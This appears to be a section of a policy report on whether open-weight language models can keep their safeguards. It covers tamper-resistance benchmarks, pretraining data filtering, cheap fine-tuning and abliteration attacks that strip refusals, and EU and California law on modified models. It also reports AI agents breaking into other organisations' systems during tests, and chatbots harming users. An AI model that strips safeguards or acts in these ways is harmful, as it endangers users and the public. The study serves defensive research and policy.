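### The Waterloo comparison of 21 models

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences survive only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers test them. Each team also used its own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the results.

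*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test built by a group led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. It subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models appeared very harmful despite having lost most of their ability, including one that fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

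For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size gave no protection.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The TAR version did best, and its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, though some came from ignoring the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

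The defences did better against mild tampering. Against a short attack with very little harmful data, one carefully tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Another made a model somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning. A supplier might use such defences to keep honest startups from accidentally making a model less safe, but they would not stop an attacker.

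The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 models could lose their protections. That slightly overstates the result, because the 21 include base models, which had little protection to lose. The failure of all five defended models is stronger evidence. Hossain told the university that current defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe if someone modifies it. The comparison did not include models that had never learned the dangerous material.

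### Leaving biological threats out of the training text

Unlearning tends to fail because it hides knowledge more than it erases it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never read about biological threats would be harder to retrain. The researchers came mainly from AISI and from EleutherAI, which had published the model Chai used.

The filter in "Deep Ignorance" had two stages. First, a simple program searched all the training text for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents passed because they contained too few of these terms. A small classifier then read the rest to separate hazardous text from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. The whole filtering run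 took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used in the final phase. For a third model, the team applied both stages of the filter to the final phase's text, which removed only about 5% of the documents. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

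For comparison, Deep Ignorance applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. One version also trained the model to resist direct interference with that activity.

A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats by always choosing the longest answer. Deep Ignorance therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a harder version of the test in which the model judges each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

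The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots, so it is unclear how well the result applies to commercial products.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

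The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. The test was demanding because the attackers retrained the models on the same documents that had supplied the filter's word list, and a real attacker might not have documents that match the filter so closely.

Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, while the same training quickly disabled circuit breaking. This is probably the most useful result for startups. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its old support tickets may weaken its refusals, but won't accidentally teach it virology.

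The protection is less impressive against a deliberate attacker. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the tokens each model was trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing.

The attacker also needs the right text, which may be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions in this research area cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, which a government could easily manage but a lone amateur probably could not. If somebody published a suitable collection or a retrained model, others could use it instead of doing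 this work themselves.

The team also trained models on false biology to deepen their ignorance. This did little to hinder attackers and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Dangerous information from outside the model

Filtering training data limits the knowledge stored in a model's weights, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A startup that connects a filtered model to a search engine could therefore restore some of the missing ability without changing the weights.

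Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied passages, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences worked when attackers combined fine-tuning with those passages.

This limit may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. A model could still explain the paper, combine it with others or correct the person's mistakes. A model ignorant of a subject may also be worse at finding the right sources, as human novices are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

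For a closed model, the same limit could be an advantage. A supplier could train one ignorant model for all customers and connect it to a database of hazardous biology only for approved laboratories.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that is precise, specialised and confined to a small part of the training text, such as the details of how a virus spreads. A model cannot easily infer these details from novels and news reports.

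Filtering training data seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model may need to see some abusive text in training to recognise abuse. It can also insult someone or agree to a harmful request without any specialist knowledge.

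Most harms in consumer products are of this second kind. The Chai character that encouraged a man to die needed no technical knowledge, and Kumma needed only common knowledge to say where people keep knives. A supplier would have to remove much of ordinary fiction and conversation from the training data to keep a model from learning how people flatter, plead or manipulate. The resulting model would be a poor companion or storyteller.

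Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both need general programming skill. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. Moonshot's experience is discouraging, since Kimi K3.1 Pro remained very good at hacking after the cuts.

Results are uneven even within science. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields has worked better than filtering out niche topics, and that OpenAI's filtering of hazardous biology was ineffective in gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

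### Newer experiments

Later studies support the basic idea but disagree about how long the protection lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical words and phrases from the model and trained it on the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, with a figure of about 1/30.

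Filtering words also made the model much harder to retrain. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning, compared with 1.5 times as many after document filtering, the method in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects, filters and measures differ, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a tenfold advantage is not typical of document filtering.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can still learn when to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the word-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while refusing few others. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The kind of filter can therefore affect how well a supplier's other safeguards work.

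Casper and colleagues had suggested building tamper resistance during the original training instead of afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this by filtering out medical documents and then using some of them to train the model in reverse. In simplified form, ordinary training changes the weights by

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(ordinary text),

where ∇ℓ is the direction in which prediction errors grow fastest and η is the step size. Once every 50 steps, they instead made the change

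θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text),

which makes the model worse at medicine. The number *c* sets how strongly.

For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 15 to 20 books of text. In longer attacks, the model also lost its advantage over word filtering on medical questions. The method could be a useful addition to filtering if the trend continues in much larger models, which nobody has yet shown.

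Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, got a more discouraging result with models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80 for the largest model. Filtering gives little protection when an attacker can easily obtain the missing data.

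Missing knowledge may not fully explain why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment that rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers. Under certain attacks, the rescaled model was slower to retrain than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Slow retraining therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the hazardous knowledge. The experiment covered only a limited kind of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the original resistance came from the missing knowledge.

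### What developers use

Data filtering is already fairly common, though developers say little about it. Casper and colleagues examined documents for the most-downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten leading open-weight developers. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, though some may have tried it without reporting it.

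The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data from a model's training text. Filters aimed at individual harms are still to come. Developers of biological models have gone further. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2 was trained on genomes that exclude viruses infecting humans, animals and plants, and that ESM3-open's training data excludes many viral proteins.

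The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but advises developers to combine it with others. That is sensible advice for a supplier about to train a new model, but a startup that downloads a finished model can't apply it because the model has already been trained on the text that filtering would have removed.

### Problems that remain unsolved

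Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*, so their review isn't an independent judgment of filtering, but they are frank about the method's weaknesses. Filters have to work in many languages and on images as well as text. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long and expensive training run. A model might also piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, and nobody can yet predict when this will happen.

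These safeguards are also hard to test, because an attacker can change a model in many ways, and a defence that stops one may fail against another. Researchers do not know which attacks a test must include, or whether to measure resistance in training steps, tokens, money or human effort.

A developer could also keep part of a model on its own computers and publish the rest. This would preserve some control, but the two parts would have to communicate constantly, which would slow the model down. Attackers can already reconstruct small hidden parts, and it is unclear how much a developer would have to withhold.

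Better ways to trace models would help after release. Outsiders could not establish which model Kumma was using, and a hidden mark in the weights might have identified it. But fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing one can erase the marks now available. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other, but doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

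Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies have little incentive to work on these problems. The research is risky, and even a successful defence will stop only attackers below a certain level of skill and money.

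## The European Union's rule for companies that modify a model

No known safeguard in a model's weights can stop everyone who wants to remove it, so a law could put duties on the companies that remove safeguards or sell the results. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, puts duties on some companies that modify models. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on models, identifies those companies mainly by how much computing they used, but removing a model's refusals takes very little computing.

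### Who has which duties

The Act has separate rules for models and for the products that companies build on them, which it calls AI systems. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The table is a simplified guide to the current text, which appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

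| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, for the most advanced models | Also test the model against attack, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
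| Provider of an AI system | The company that offers the finished product under its own name | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, mark generated content, avoid prohibited practices, and meet stricter rules for high-risk uses |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system in its work | Avoid prohibited uses, and supervise high-risk systems |

Systemic risk means large-scale harm that could come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

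Suppose a startup sells a companion chatbot that runs on a model it rents or downloads from another company. That company is the model provider, and the startup is the system provider. A care home that offers the chatbot to its residents is a deployer, but someone who chats with it at home is not, because the Act excludes personal use. A startup in California or Singapore has the same duties as a European one if it offers the chatbot in the EU.

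### The one-third rule

The startup's position is less clear if it fine-tunes the model, because the Act does not define when a modified model becomes a new one with a new provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

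If a startup doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the startup uses a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally treats a text model as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

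The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators and customers need new information about it. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same text. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first, and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

A company that passes the threshold usually takes on duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But a company that significantly changes a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models, including testing and risk reduction.

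When a startup fine-tunes a model through an API, it chooses the examples but the supplier runs the training, so it can be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and considers control of the weights an important factor. Because the supplier holds the weights, it may remain responsible for how its customers' training changes the model.

### A worked example

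For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens used in training. For a model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a startup then removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 250,000 tokens, equivalent to a thousand short examples.

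| | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | About 667 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Fixed threshold, if the original figure is unknown | About 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The startup's fine-tuning | 250,000 | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ |

The fine-tuning falls short of the one-third threshold by a factor of about 2.7 million, and would fall short of the fixed threshold by a factor of more than 300,000. The number of weights appears in the compute calculations for both the fine-tuning and the original training, so it cancels out. For this kind of training, the rule effectively depends on whether the startup used a third as many tokens as the original developer.

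Abliteration may take even less computing. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to changing the weights, so the work of finding the refusal direction might not count.

Retraining can also change a model's knowledge without reaching the threshold. A third of the *Deep Ignorance* models' original training was about 183 billion tokens, 600 times what the attackers used to retrain them on biological threats.

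Under this rule, a company that trains the 70-billion-weight model on 700 billion tokens of law reports and preserves its refusals becomes a model provider, while a company that removes every refusal with 250,000 tokens probably does not. This makes some sense if the purpose is to keep documentation up to date, because the first company has added far more data. It makes much less sense as a way of identifying companies that have made a model dangerous.

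### Could removing safeguards count anyway?

The amount of computing used to modify a model is only an indicator of whether the modification counts, so a smaller one could still count if it significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that other criteria could also make a change significant. The guidelines list generality, capabilities and systemic risk as alternatives, so a significant change in any one of them should be enough.

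But the European Commission has given modifiers little reason to expect this. Its *General FAQ* says that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and that most fine-tuning will not bring these duties. A startup could reasonably rely on that answer, though neither document is binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

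The argument from systemic risk also fails for most models under the Act's definition. Training the model in the example took about a twelfth of the computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission had classified the model as posing systemic risk for another reason, the startup would have no such risk to increase. The startup could also argue that its changes left the model's knowledge and abilities intact. Tests of abliterated models largely support this, although they show some side effects.

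The argument is stronger for the most advanced models. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class must reduce the risks those models pose, and refusals are one way to do so. A startup might object that removing refusals doesn't matter, because the Commission's guidelines tie systemic risk to a model's abilities and don't let a developer escape the class by pointing to its safeguards. But removing refusals makes a model more dangerous even though it stays in the same class. The Commission would have a reasonable case against a company that sold such a model in the EU with its refusals removed, but it would be testing a new interpretation.

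Winning the case would matter only for these advanced models. If the Commission treated the startup in the example as a model provider, the startup would have to describe its fine-tuning, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its thousand training examples. It could then still sell a model that refuses nothing. A company that removed the refusals from a model with systemic risk would have to test the model and reduce its risks, which would be hard to reconcile with advertising that it never refuses a request.

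Another possibility is that the original developer remains responsible. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying this for modifications below the threshold, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Commission's reasoning supports this reading. The Commission shifts duties to companies that make very large modifications partly because the original developer could not reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. Any developer can now foresee that people will remove the refusals from an open-weight model. The developer of an advanced open-weight model should therefore include this in its risk assessment, as OpenAI did when it trained a version of gpt-oss to be dangerous before releasing the model.

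Keeping the original developer responsible works better for rented models than for downloaded ones. The Act does not require a modifier to tell the developer what it has changed. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require reports and audits and to restrict fine-tuning. A company that rents out a model can insist on such terms, but one that publishes weights often doesn't know who has downloaded them, and strict terms could disqualify it from the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not settle whether many small modifications can add up to a large one.

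### Rules that apply whatever the computing

A startup that is not subject to the duties of a model provider is still the provider of an AI system. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and mark the text its product generates in a way that software can detect. These duties help prevent deception, but a labelled chatbot can still give someone instructions for making ransomware.

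The Act also prohibits some practices outright. A company may not offer a system that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also may not offer one that distorts people's behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and cover stripped and unmodified models.

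Companion apps such as Chai come closest to falling under these bans. A chatbot that begs a lonely user to stay, because such replies score well for engagement, could qualify as manipulative. But a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposeful, that it led the user to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm was likely. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, though many lonely people are also old, ill or poor. The bans are less likely to cover Kumma, the talking bear. Its directions to the knives were dangerous, but it was answering a question, not using a child's age to change the child's behaviour.

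Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products made for this purpose. It also covers products that can foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban, lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the measures a provider could use.

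Under this ban, a startup that removed an image generator's refusals and sold it without filters could break the law even if the edit took very little computing. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), though the Act sets lower limits for small companies. Lawmakers could write the same kind of test for other harms, since the test depends on what a product can do and how well its provider has protected it.

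For now the ban has little effect on language models. Its rule on intimate material covers images, video, audio and similar material. Its rule on child abuse material borrows a definition from an older directive about visual depictions and live performances, so it probably doesn't cover written stories like those in AI Dungeon. It is also unclear how the ban applies to someone who publishes an image generator with refusals that others can easily remove. The publisher is probably safe if removing the refusals by abliteration counts as a significant technical modification, but may need stronger safeguards if abliteration takes too little time and money to count.

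The effect of a change also matters under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company becomes the new provider of a high-risk system if it makes an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Removing safeguards could count as such a change, however little computing it takes. But these rules have been postponed to December 2, 2027, and most companion apps and games are not high-risk. An AI component in a toy might be high-risk if its failure would endanger a child and the toy needs an outside safety assessment, but the rules for such products start only in August 2028.

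The existing rules for AI systems therefore fill part of the gap, because they cover only certain harms and uses. A company can still sell a general chatbot that no longer refuses harmful requests if it labels the product and avoids the prohibited practices. National authorities supervise products that startups build on another company's model. The Commission's AI Office, which has the most contact with model developers, generally supervises a product only if the same company or corporate group made both the product and the model.

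### Open-weight models

The Act has fewer requirements for providers of open-source models. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or a separate set for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

A model counts as open-source under the Act only if its provider publishes the weights, a description of the model's structure and information on how to use it. The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence that forbids commercial use or requires large companies to buy a separate licence does not qualify, so an open-weight model may not be open-source in the Act's sense. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger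 public safety.

A qualifying provider must at least describe the model's abilities and limitations in public. The guidelines do not mention safety training here, but if regulators counted its absence as a limitation, startups would get the honest label that Mistral 7B did not have at its release.

None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk. The developer of an advanced open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, including the duty to reduce risks, which is harder to meet once others have the weights.

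Under the guidelines, the person who develops a model and uploads it to a repository such as Hugging Face is the provider, and the repository is not. But the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an abliterated model for free may fall outside the rules even if the Commission lowers its threshold.

### Suppliers that exclude the EU

A startup can also become a model provider without changing the model. Suppose it obtains a model outside the EU and builds it into an app that it sells in the EU. The model's developer is normally still the provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, including in other companies' products, the Commission treats the startup as the provider.

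This rule ensures that every model in use in the EU has a provider who is responsible for it. It also prevents a startup from ignoring a developer's ban on European use and then claiming the developer is responsible. But the startup may find the duties almost impossible to perform. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen, and for a model with systemic risk it would also have to do the testing and risk reduction. The limit on a modifier's duties would not apply, because the startup has not modified the model.

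A startup that uses an excluded model without removing any of its refusals can have far heavier duties than one that removes all refusals from an ordinary model. The first startup can avoid the heavier duties by choosing another model, and the rule will probably lead most companies to do so.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Model providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A withdrawal order would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

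The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, just before these powers did. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including the new ban, the delays for high-risk systems and stronger inspection powers for the AI Office. None of them concerns the one-third rule, which appears only in the guidelines. The Commission could therefore change the rule without new legislation. In 2025 it promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market developed.

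The first known inquiries under the new powers concern large laboratories. In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the office had already received documents the companies volunteered but found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

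*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may follow in December or January, and a Commission statement that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies had not meant their agents to reach real targets. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

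These cases will test the limits of the Commission's power over developers that hold their own weights, keep logs and answer its letters. A small company that sells a stripped model may do none of these things, and the Commission has not publicly opened a case against such a company.

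## California: a vetoed bill on modified models and a law on companion chatbots

The EU's computing threshold leaves out almost every startup that removes a model's refusals. California has tried two other ways to hold companies responsible. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of very large models to guard against harm from some modified copies. SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companies that offer companion chatbots, whichever model they use.

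### Which copies SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

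The original developer also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", which came in four kinds:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software.

An abliterated copy would probably have belonged to the second kind, since abliteration edits the weights without further training. Taken literally, the definition of fine-tuned copies leaves out a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars, although that is enough to remove a model's refusals. This was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) analysed a version from that July in which derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with no mention of a minimum cost. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the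 bill, still describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court might also have decided that a cheaply fine-tuned copy inside an app was a copy "combined with other software".

### What the original developer had to do

The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model and to explain how their tests allowed for later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards. The tests concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and harms of similar gravity.

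Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing such harm, and could not have released the model if the risk was still unreasonable. A developer of a large open-weight model would therefore have needed a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss with its refusals removed.

The bill would also have required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model's training and of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. A shutdown would have stopped products that startups ran through the developer's API, but copies that startups had downloaded would have kept running.

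The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise describes developers' liability as limited to models they "directly control". But the bill limited only the shutdown and incident-reporting duties to copies under the developer's control, and the duty to take reasonable care also applied to derivatives outside that control.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training computing cost $150 million, the maximum would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, also bans contracts that shift this liability to customers,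 so a supplier could not have used its licence to make a startup pay.

### Objections from open-model developers

Developers of open models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers or control what strangers did with them. They also feared the bill would discourage companies from publishing the weights that startups and researchers depend on.

The bill's supporters had a good answer about shutdown, since the final definition plainly excludes copies outside the developer's control. They also pointed out that small companies had little to fear. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, treated any company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a developer, whatever the cost. More companies would have reached that threshold as computing became cheaper. The final version added the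 $10 million minimum, and anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no obligations, according to the section-by-section summary. The sponsors also removed the bill's only criminal penalty, which was for lying in a business statement. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called the result the best light-touch bill that supporters could hope for.

The supporters' answer about modified copies is weaker. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page defending the bill, says a developer could publish the weights of any covered model if safety tests gave acceptable results. But removing refusals is cheap, and no known defence reliably prevents it. If a copy without refusals could help someone cause mass casualties, the developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights. Supporters could reasonably reply that nobody should publish such a model.

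The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. The first exclusion resembles OpenAI's marginal-risk argument for releasing gpt-oss, but with a stricter baseline. Information available only from another covered model did not count as publicly accessible, so a developer could not have excused a dangerous release by arguing that a rival's equally large model already provided the same information.

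### Newsom's veto

In the veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill put strict requirements on even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether a company used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

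The cases in this report partly support Newsom. Chai's early companion app ran on a model with 6 billion weights, far too small for SB 1047 to cover. But the bill was about catastrophes, and the evidence on hacking suggests that small models often can't cause one, even when they don't refuse requests. A size threshold makes more sense for identifying models that could help with a cyberattack than for identifying models that could harm a lonely user.

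In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main author, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

### SB 243 and the company that runs the chatbot

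The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has no computing threshold and applies to any "operator" who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the product can do, so an operator has the same duties whether it rents a model, downloads one or trains its own.

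Since January 1, 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Before letting a chatbot talk to users, they must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

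An operator that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against some sexual content. The rule on sexual content covers only explicit images and statements directly telling a child to engage in sexual conduct, so a written description of sex might not break it.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, without identifying any users. They must measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

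The law excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A game character loses the exemption if it can discuss self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, which AI Dungeon's storyteller could do. So does a voice device that sustains a relationship or is likely to provoke an emotional response. Kumma, the talking bear, would probably have lost the exemption on both grounds.

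A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law itself provides no civil penalties for the state to collect, so enforcement depends heavily on people learning that a company broke the law and showing that the violation harmed them.

### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with much stricter ones. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so they will no longer be able to avoid the rules by not asking users' ages.

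Apps will get age information mostly from the phone's operating system or app store. On the web, operators will have to meet a standard that the state's attorney general is still writing. The proposed version does not let them rely on a user's own statement of age.

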